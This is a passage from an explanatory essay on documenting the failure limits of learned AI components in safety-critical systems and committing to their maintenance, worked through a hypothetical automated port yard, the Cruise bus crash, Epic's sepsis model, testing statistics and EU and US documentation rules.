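# Conditions for using AI in safety-critical systems: documented limits and continuing maintenance

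## Why learned components need conditions on their use

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, ventilators, train brakes and chemical plant controllers. Engineers traditionally built such systems from parts that follow written rules. Many now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These components might pick out pedestrians in a camera image or look for tumours in a scan.

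Engineers, regulators and researchers have recommended two conditions for using these components. The organisation using the system should understand where the model fails, and it should commit to maintaining the model for as long as it stays in use. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries included both conditions in a voluntary guidance document, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work. "Operational technology" means computers that control physical equipment, and the document is meant for operators of facilities such as power plants and waterworks. The agencies called it "vital" that operators understand when an AI system can give inaccurate results, including its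 ratio of false alarms to true ones. They also advised operators to assess whether they can maintain AI before adopting it, and to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to running without it.

Others have reached parts of the same position. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of US experts, called for disclosure of models, training data and test methods, continual monitoring, and upgrades to deployed systems after an incident reveals a fault. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, listed maintenance among five lessons from self-driving cars in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers learned models of how an environment behaves, argues that every update can invalidate earlier assumptions, so the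 power to approve a version or roll it back is a safety matter and should not wait for the administrators.

### The parties and the terms, in a port yard

A hypothetical example illustrates the terms. A container port runs automated trucks in its yard, each with a camera and a learned detector that searches the images for people so that the truck can stop for them. Dock workers still cross the yard on foot, and the fleet encounters people 10,000 times a month.

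The developer is the organisation that trained the detector or sells the truck containing it. The deployer is the port. The safety authority is whoever can refuse or stop use on safety grounds. This might be the port's safety manager or an outside regulator, whose legal powers vary by sector. Knowledge and control are divided among these parties. For example, the developer knows which images went into training, and the port knows that the night shift has changed its overalls.

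Safety work usually begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and trace the causes of each. In the yard, one hazard is a truck that fails to stop for a person, and the causes might include a dirty lens, a worn brake or a detector that misses the person. The National Academies define risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. No system has zero risk, and they count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates.

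Engineers then state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The committee's example is a driver-assistance system for use only on freeways, in daytime and good weather. For the port, the conditions might be paved lanes, working floodlights and no fog. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The safety case for the trucks would combine brake tests, detector results and the rules that keep pedestrians out of certain lanes.

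Both conditions are recorded in writing. A documented limitation describes where, when or on whom a model is known or suspected to fail, such as "untested on people who are crouching". A maintenance plan commits the deployer to monitor, update and, if necessary, retire the model. It specifies who is responsible, what triggers action and how the work is funded.

One reason for such a plan is drift, a change after deployment in the data a model receives, or in what those data mean, that can lower its performance. For example, if the port replaces its orange floodlights with white ones, every night image changes even though nobody has altered the detector.

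### What differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software also has bugs, and careful companies also maintain it. Three properties of learned components make the two conditions more pressing.

A conventional component has a written functional specification that testers can check its behaviour against. For a learned component, as the National Academies observe, the training examples are the specification. Nobody can collect an image of every possible scene, so this specification always has gaps, and safety depends on the model behaving sensibly in scenes the examples don't cover. The examples may also contain a rule that nobody intended, which is much harder for a reviewer to notice in a large set of photographs than in a written specification. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

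The errors are also statistical, in a sense that needs some care. Aviation engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware. For software they ask for a rigorous development process instead, on the view that code is either correct or not. Ganesh Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, takes up the question of where learned components belong. As Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out, a model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input every time. It does not fail at random as a worn relay might. The chance element lies in which inputs turn up. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

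P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) · P(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x*, and 1(*x*) equals one if the model's answer to *x* is wrong and zero if it is right. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and where it is used.

Suppose the port's detector misses one person in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. If 1 percent of the 10,000 monthly encounters between trucks and people happen in heavy rain, the expected number of misses is 9,900/10,000 + 100/100, or about two a month. If that share rises to 20 percent in a wet season, the expected number is 8,000/10,000 + 2,000/100, or about 21. Misses increase about tenfold even though the model hasn't changed. A miss doesn't always cause an injury, since the person may step aside or another sensor may stop the truck. The port could park the trucks in heavy rain, but it would have no reason to if it knew only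 the dry-weather miss rate.

Training tends to make this worse. Learning methods usually minimise average error, partly by allowing more mistakes on rare cases. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system developed with data from a university hospital's patients and then installed where many patients are military veterans or live in rural areas. Cases that were rare in training are common there, so the error rate rises.

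The remaining difference, and the hardest to remove, is that some of the assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before deployment. Developers can add a second component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. But a neural network tends to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar kinds in some respect that never varied during training, the alarm may stay off. To estimate how often this happens, developers hold back some known unusual inputs and count how many trigger the alarm. The estimate is good only if those inputs resemble the ones that will turn up later, which developers cannot test before deployment.

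Even a diligent developer will therefore hand over an incomplete list of limits. This seems to be the best argument for requiring both documented limits and continuing maintenance, because maintenance is how the deployer deals with failures that nobody could have listed. The committee calls this process an "outer loop", in which engineers detect novel situations in service, collect data on them and retrain the model. The committee treats the loop as a requirement in open environments, where new things will always appear.

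### The National Academies study and its two numbers

The committee studied only learned components in machines that act on the physical world, mainly automated vehicles, health-care robots and the power grid. It left out chatbots and the broader debate about AI safety, including privacy, fairness and economic harm. It described its work as a snapshot of knowledge and practice at the end of 2024. Models have progressed quickly in the almost two years since, so its statements about what they can do need checking against newer evidence. Its points about specification and untestable assumptions should remain valid longer, because they do not depend on how accurate the models are.

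The central finding of the National Academies report is that learned components do not yet meet the standards expected of safety-critical systems. The statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will work equally well in every condition they encounter. The best image-recognition model correctly classified 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That is an error rate of 3 percent, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one in a billion. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

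The 30-million-fold difference between the two figures means very little. The 97.0 percent comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) and is the share of images for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right 84.3 percent of the time. By that measure, the committee was too generous to the model, although the model was also five years old by the study's cut-off. Many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would also not matter to a safety engineer.

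The bigger problem is that the figures measure different things. ImageNet accuracy is a rate per photograph. The committee gave no unit for its one-in-a-billion figure, but aviation uses the same number as a target for failures that could destroy an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an average probability per flight hour in its circular *AC 25.1309-1B*. To convert one rate to the other, an engineer has to know how many images the system takes, how it combines them, how often the hazard arises and what other safeguards back up the camera.

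Pai carries out such a conversion for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The target is modest, at fewer than two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, because the pilot's own eyes remain the main safeguard. The camera supplies 12 images on each approach, and the system confirms a sign when it detects one in at least six of them. If the model misses the sign in 10 percent of images, the binomial formula gives a chance of about 5 in 100,000 that it misses seven or more of the 12, which is well within the target.

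This works only if the images are independent, and Pai is clear that they are not, because they show the same sign, seconds apart, in the same glare. If every fault that spoiled one image spoiled all 12, the system would miss one sign in ten. Pai defends the formula as a way to set a requirement for the model, but insists that engineers then verify the model on realistic, correlated data.

The committee's contrast reasonably supports the modest claim that nobody should expect a learned component to meet a demanding safety target by itself. The committee draws roughly the same lesson when it suggests backing up cameras with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and building models that report their own uncertainty. The two numbers do not measure how large the gap is for a given truck or scanner.

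### Cummings and the Cruise bus crash

Much of the argument for maintenance comes from Cummings. Her earlier article, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), described learned vision systems as brittle, meaning that they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. For example, they may not recognize a motorcycle lying on the road after an accident. She complained that companies were passing off demonstrations as tests. On NASA's nine-level scale of technical readiness, she placed self-driving cars at level 6, a prototype shown in a "relevant" environment, rather than level 7, which requires a realistic one. She argued that anyone who buys or approves such a system needs clear criteria for judging whether it can operate in its intended domain. She did not ask for perfection, which she thought could deprive society of useful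 applications such as slow shuttles in protected areas, a setting similar to a fenced port yard.

Her five lessons followed in 2023, after she had served as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. First, human error in driving moves into the code. Second, failure modes are hard to predict. Third, statistical estimates cannot replace judgement under uncertainty. Fourth, maintaining AI is as important as creating it. Fifth, regulators have to look at the whole system, because a stopped car can block a street or a fire engine. On the fourth lesson, she wrote that models need constant updating to reflect new vehicles, construction zones and traffic patterns, and warned of drift when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

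Cummings's example was a crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise called it a fender-bender and said no one was hurt (Associated Press, *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus*, 2023). According to Cummings, the model had estimated the position of the rear of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct lidar data.

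Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the regulator, gives a somewhat different account. As the bus pulled out from a stop, the software detected both of its sections, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It installed a correction on 25 March and recalled the affected software, which ran on 300 vehicles.

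That date makes the crash a weaker example of drift. Nothing in the filing suggests that the city's buses had changed. The company had changed its own software, and the new version handled a rare manoeuvre badly. The case still supports Cummings's broader claim, but it adds a complication she did not draw out, which is that maintenance includes updates, and an update can introduce a fault as well as remove one. In her June 2025 slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (Cummings, 2025), she again listed maintenance and risk management as "key".

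Cruise was also an unusually easy case because it wrote the software, and it or General Motors owned every car. The company could find the fault, correct it and update every car within two days. The port in the example buys its trucks from someone else. If the detector begins to miss people, the port's staff will probably be the first to notice, but they will need the developer to retrain it.

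## Finding out where a model fails

Before the port's trucks start carrying containers, somebody has to find out when the detector misses people. One overall error rate isn't enough, because the port needs to know in which conditions to slow or park the trucks. The National Academies committee describes a promising alternative called scenario-driven development, in which engineers divide the operational design domain into scenarios, set an error target for each and test each separately. They also check whether the model's stated confidence is reliable and whether the model depends on cues unrelated to the task.

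### Scenarios and error targets

A scenario combines a task with the conditions around it, such as a truck turning at a lane crossing on a rainy night while someone walks out from behind a stack of containers. The committee wants the catalogue of scenarios to cover the whole domain, which is more realistic for a warehouse machine than for a car on public roads. A fenced yard is closer to the warehouse, but even there, three kinds of light, three of weather, three postures and three kinds of clothing already make 81 combinations. Since any one team will overlook things, the committee suggests that several teams write the requirements independently and compare them. The people who test the model should also collect their own data instead of using the training team's.

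The target for each scenario depends on how bad an error could be and on what other safeguards could prevent it from causing an injury. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the requirement for the reactor's protection software was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. For aircraft flight control, it might be one failure in a billion flight hours. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives both figures and derives such requirements from a safety analysis of the wider system.

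Pai shows how the derivation works for the taxiing aircraft. A faulty alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows one per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it, and assign each component a share of the allowed rate. The share for missed signs was four in 10,000 flights. Because an average flight passes two signs, the target for each taxi operation was two in 10,000.

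The port can do a similar calculation. Suppose each truck also has a laser scanner on its bumper, which stops the truck in 99 of every 100 cases where the camera's detector misses someone. In nine out of ten of the remaining cases, the person steps clear, so one miss in 1,000 leads to an injury. If the port tolerates at most one injury in 100 months, or about eight years, the detector may miss ten people a month, which is 0.1 percent of 10,000 monthly encounters.

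That target holds only if the scanner works as well as assumed. If heavy rain scatters the laser so that the scanner catches 90 in 100 instead of 99, the camera's tolerable miss rate in rain falls to 0.01 percent, and rain is also when the camera performs worst. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that two components fail independently, even if they were developed independently. They have little doubt that adding such a second component makes a system more reliable, but the size of the benefit is very hard to measure.

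Targets can also be looser where less is at stake, for example in a loading bay where trucks move at walking pace. Developers can build these differences into training by giving more weight to errors in the most dangerous scenarios, so that the model does not improve its average by doing worse in them.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a detector misses a fraction *p* of people. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

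(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The port tests the detector in 3,000 daylight encounters, and it misses nobody. The upper bound on its miss rate is therefore 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. That just meets the target but still allows ten misses a month, though the true rate may be far lower. The earlier calculation for dry and rainy weather assumed one miss in 10,000 when dry, and the port would need 30,000 encounters without a miss to demonstrate that. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent.

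At night the detector misses 12 people in 400 encounters, or 3 percent. If a tenth of the month's encounters happen at night, that means about 30 misses a month, three times what the port can tolerate for the whole yard. If the testers had pooled their results, they would have reported 12 misses in 3,400 encounters, or 0.35 percent, and the night problem would have looked like a slight shortfall everywhere. In heavy rain the testers manage only 60 encounters, all without a miss. That is too few to rule out a miss rate of 5 percent (3/60), so the detector could be worse in rain than at night.

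Testing all 81 combinations this thoroughly would take 243,000 encounters, or about two years of the yard's traffic, so engineers have to merge scenarios, stage encounters with dummies or use simulation. Simulation is often the only way to collect rare and dangerous cases, but a model may behave differently on images from a real camera.

Testing long enough to verify the strictest targets is impractical. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand of them. Butler and Finelli made the same argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that, for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running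 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell as engineers removed bugs. On that trend, though, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. This is a good reason to put other safeguards around a learned component. With the scanner in place, the port's detector needs a miss rate of 0.1 percent, which the port can test.

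Assessors can establish somewhat more by combining tests with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this for self-driving cars, using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that existing evidence supports, and the method derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. It can yield useful claims from limited prior knowledge, but someone has to justify that knowledge, which is harder for a learned component than for code that engineers can read.

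All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) call that assumption approximate at best in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, since a vehicle's successive decisions affect one another. If the port films the same 40 dockers during one dry week, its 3,000 encounters provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would. Counting every video frame as a trial would overstate the evidence even more.

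Salako and Muhammad focus mainly on how companies record errors. They consider a safety monitor that either lets a vehicle proceed or intervenes, and a log of 50,000 decisions that includes two misses and two false alarms. Many logs would give only the total of four errors. They show that an assessor who has only this total can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious. However, separating the two kinds of error takes work. If a truck brakes and nobody is hurt, it may not have needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had kept going.

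### Calibration and spurious cues

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each detection, and the truck brakes when the score passes a threshold. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its detections are correct. Of 1,000 detections at 90 percent confidence, about 900 should be people. Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Platt scaling, one method the National Academies describe, passes the scores through a curve with two adjustable parameters. Fitting the curve takes little data, but the data must resemble what the model will receive in service.

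Testers need to check calibration in each scenario separately. Suppose the port's detector reports 80 percent confidence both by day and by night, but is right 90 percent of the time by day and 70 percent by night. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 80 percent, which matches the reported confidence, and testers who check only the average will miss that the scores are too high at night. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 7 percent of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 7 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help doctors identify which patients are more likely to develop it.

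A model can also do well in tests by relying on a spurious cue, as the bear detector did with snow. An ordinary test will not reveal this if the test images contain the same cue. If nearly everyone in the yard's training images is wearing a high-visibility vest, for example, the detector may have learned to find vests. Testers can edit out the vests or swap the backgrounds and see whether the detections change, but this works only for cues that somebody has thought of. They can also use explanation tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The committee compares these tools to software debuggers, which are useful but take a lot of labour.

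### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

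Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). An external validation uses data from outside the developer's own study. The Michigan test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays.

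Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this predictor can improve a model's score without providing an earlier warning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in later studies elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

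Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems after each switched to the new version. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

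| Health system | AUC | Score threshold needed | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The hospital still mattered about as much as the version. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems, so at its best site it slightly outperformed the new model at its worst site. Thresholds differed even more between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 percent of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model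 is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital, which are more common at large referral centres.

The last column of the table shows a limit that an AUC does not measure. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases.

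The study probably overstates the model's performance a little. Its definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. False alarms remained a heavy burden, as staff would have had to investigate 24 to 69 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

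### Why high average ability does not locate failures

The sepsis model does one job, but many developers now start from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many jobs. General systems can perform very well on average. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) presents a study published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system worked through simulated cases where it had to ask questions and order tests. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

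Those large advantages are a strong argument for using such systems. But a hospital also has to decide which diagnoses need a second opinion, and an average success rate doesn't help much with that. A success rate of 80 percent in 1,000 emergency cases means 200 errors. Those errors might be scattered at random or include all 30 patients with a torn aorta, and the success rate would be the same. Weaknesses can be harder to find in a more capable model, because a tester needs about 100 cases to see a few failures at a failure rate of 3 percent, but several thousand at 0.1 percent.

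Physical tasks raise the same problem. The National Academies describe a robot that had learned to grasp objects, but its success rate dropped drastically when engineers changed the scene or the shape of the gripper. A high average success rate in the original laboratory would not have shown which of those changes mattered.

General-purpose models also complicate the procedure, because safety engineers begin with the environment and its hazards, and the developer of a foundation model may know neither. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave that work to whoever builds the application. Because nobody understands in detail how these models produce their outputs, testers must rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). Bloomfield and Rushby consider the resulting confidence to be very low. Mathematical verification could in principle cover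 every input in a defined range, but the committee's review of work up to 2024 found that the methods could only handle models orders of magnitude smaller than leading perception models. MAI-DxO's results don't show whether that gap has narrowed, since a model can become much more accurate without becoming easier to verify.

### Failures that testing cannot reveal

Tests can only cover scenarios that somebody has listed or happened to sample. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice.

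Software can pass every test against its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements leave out a hazard. Aviation accidents suggest that such omissions are a bigger problem than inadequate verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the safety analysis had not properly addressed a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

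The main remedy is hazard analysis by people who know the work, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that automated checks can replace these people's skill and experience. At the port, the engineers might talk to crane drivers, night-shift supervisors and the lashers who secure the containers. A lasher might mention that people sometimes lie under a trailer to free a jammed lock. The training and test data may contain no images of this, but once the engineers know it happens, they can stage it with a dummy and record the result as a limit.

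Engineers also choose design-basis events, which are the worst conditions that a system must withstand. For a nuclear plant, one might be the largest credible tsunami. For the port, it might be the heaviest rain in which the trucks are allowed to run. Engineers then don't have to list every milder condition, although Bloomfield and Rushby caution that it may be difficult to find a set of events that covers enough conditions for AI.

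Margins give some protection against failures that remain unknown. Pai builds one into the requirement for the sign detector. The system would meet its target even if the model missed 12.4 percent of images, but Pai allows it to miss only 10 percent. Verifying this margin takes a lot of data. Pai's formula requires at least 26,393 independent images to measure the error rate to within half the gap between those figures. The formula makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so other methods might need fewer.

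The port can add a safety margin by slowing its trucks. If a truck takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 15.5 metres to stop from 25 kilometres an hour and about 6.4 metres from 15 kilometres an hour. If the detector can first pick out people at 15 metres in the dark, the faster truck hits them, while the slower one has about two seconds before it must brake, and the camera can take many more images in that time. The extra time helps whether the detector missed the person in the first images because of glare, an unusual coat or something no one has thought of. It does not help the lasher under the trailer, whom the detector may not recognise at any distance. For that job, the port needs a rule that somebody immobilises the truck before anyone goes underneath.

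## Writing the limits down in a form others can use

The port's testers have found that the detector misses about 3 percent of people at night, and a lasher has told them that people sometimes lie under trailers. People who took no part in these discoveries depend on what the testers and the developer write down. They include the regulator, the engineer who will choose the port's next trucks, and the night-shift supervisor, who decides whether people may walk across the truck lanes.

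### Who writes each document and who checks it

AI researchers, lawmakers and safety engineers have each developed documents for this purpose, and the contents overlap.

| Document | Writer | Main readers | Contents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | Anyone considering the model | Intended use, training, test results, limitations | Usually none |
| Datasheet | Creator of a dataset | Developers who train on it | Purpose, composition, collection and cleaning of the data | Usually none |
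| EU technical file | Developer | Authorities and assessors | Design, data, signed test reports, monitoring plan | An outside body for some systems, otherwise only if an authority asks |
| EU instructions for use | Developer | Deployer | Purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, maintenance | As for the technical file |
| US medical device labelling | Manufacturer | Clinicians and patients | Directions, performance, limitations | The regulator, when it reviews the device |
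| Operational design domain specification | Developer, often with the deployer | Test engineers and operators | Measurable bounds on place, weather, light and traffic | Whoever reviews the safety case |
| Safety manual | Supplier of a component | Engineers who build it into a system | Failure rates, required upkeep, assumptions of use | A certifier, if the supplier wants a certificate |
| Safety case | Organisation responsible for the system | Safety authority | Claims, argument, evidence | An independent assessor or regulator in many sectors |

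Google produced the first model card template and Microsoft the first standard for datasheets, according to *AID-RT*, which proposes a model card for radiotherapy. Both formats are voluntary, and both describe a model or dataset separately from any machine, which limits their use in safety work. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the hazards all lie in what surrounds the software. A model card for the port's detector can include a miss rate, but the card's writer may not know that the truck also has a laser scanner.

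The EU's AI Act requires two documents for a high-risk system. Under Article 11, the developer writes a technical file before selling the system and then keeps it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, in its original text, lists nine groups of contents, including the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Authorities and assessors read this file. The deployer gets the instructions for use, which contain much of the same information, as *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes.

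The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to state in the instructions what accuracy the deployer can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and the risks from foreseeable misuse. The instructions must also give the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, including how often it is due, so one document covers both limits and maintenance. However, the article doesn't clearly require the developer to state how much each circumstance lowers accuracy, so a developer could argue that listing "low light" is enough.

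In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and simplified the paperwork for smaller firms. It also changed which rules apply to the port's trucks. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a camera system that detects people, now falls mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to carry the AI Act's requirements over to that regulation. In the meantime, the truck's manufacturer must meet the regulation's general safety requirements, but Article 13's list does not bind it directly. The regulation requires special assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2023). A detector that stops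 learning before delivery may fall outside that category.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical device labelling, which includes the manual. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document, recommends that manufacturers describe all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, doctors may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis. The draft also recommends reporting results by patient group, site and equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. Manufacturers may also need to define terms, since a hospital might record sex at birth where the manufacturer expects self-reported sex. The recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers can choose whether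 to include a model card.

Safety engineers' documents are usually more specific about operating conditions. An operational design domain specification replaces the port's "no fog" with something like "visibility of at least 200 metres". A safety manual adds assumptions of use, which are conditions the deployer must meet for the supplier's safety claims to hold. The manual for an emergency valve might give a failure rate that assumes the factory tests the valve once a year. If the factory skips the test, the supplier no longer vouches for that rate.

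### What makes a limitation usable

Many AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that developers underuse the limitations section and fill it in too vaguely for others to act on. They explained that someone with only a developer's background finds it hard to judge what could go wrong in a clinic. They recommended writing these sections with people from other disciplines and looking for likely misuse during prototype tests and practice sessions.

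A usable description of a limitation gives a measurable condition, the size of the effect, the evidence, the required response and an owner. Without an owner, the response tends not to happen. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, calls for a clear statement of the responsibilities of a system's owners and users. It also says it is critical that they use the system only in settings where it has been validated.

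*SMART*, a structured model card for clinical AI, comes close to this in its description of who a model is for. The model in its worked example predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The card restricts the model to outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis, identified by a code, and at least 12 months of medical history. Hospital software could check each of these requirements. The card's warning is much weaker, because it tells clinicians to interpret the risk estimate with clinical judgement but gives them no way to tell when the estimate is likely to be wrong.

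For the yard truck, the night result could become either of these:

| Part | Vague warning | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Low light" | Less than 50 lux at ground level in the truck lane |
| Size of the effect | "Performance may be reduced" | The detector misses 3 percent of people, and possibly as many as 4.8 percent. The upper bound in daylight is 0.1 percent |
| Evidence | None | Test in the port's own yard on dry nights, detector version 4.2: 12 misses in 400 encounters |
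| Required response | "Operators should use caution" | Lock the pedestrian gates to the truck lanes. If there are more than 20 encounters in a month, park the trucks at night |
| Owner | None | The night-shift supervisor locks the gates and counts encounters. Only the safety manager can reopen the lanes |

The limit of 20 comes from the port's tolerance of ten misses a month. The daylight tests leave open a miss rate of up to 0.1 percent, so 9,000 daylight encounters could use up nine of the ten. That leaves one for the night. With 12 misses in 400 encounters, the 95 percent upper bound on the night miss rate is 4.8 percent, and 20 encounters at that rate would produce about one miss:

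20 × 0.048 = 0.96

The yard currently has 1,000 encounters a month at night. Combining two upper bounds is stricter than necessary, but even at the measured rate of 3 percent, the port could allow only 33 a month. Operators are unlikely to close a gap that large by being more careful, so the entry requires locked gates.

Filling in the evidence also shows that nobody has tested the detector on wet nights. The port needs a separate entry for those, and another for people lying under trailers. Both entries can be usable even though nobody has measured either effect. The trailer entry could state that the effect is unknown and that the port should assume the detector misses everyone in that position. It could also state who is responsible for immobilising the truck.

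### One claim in the yard's safety case

A safety case explains why the yard is safe enough when the supervisor follows the instructions in a limitation entry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish assurance from simply making AI more reliable. Assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated bound, such as one in a million demands.

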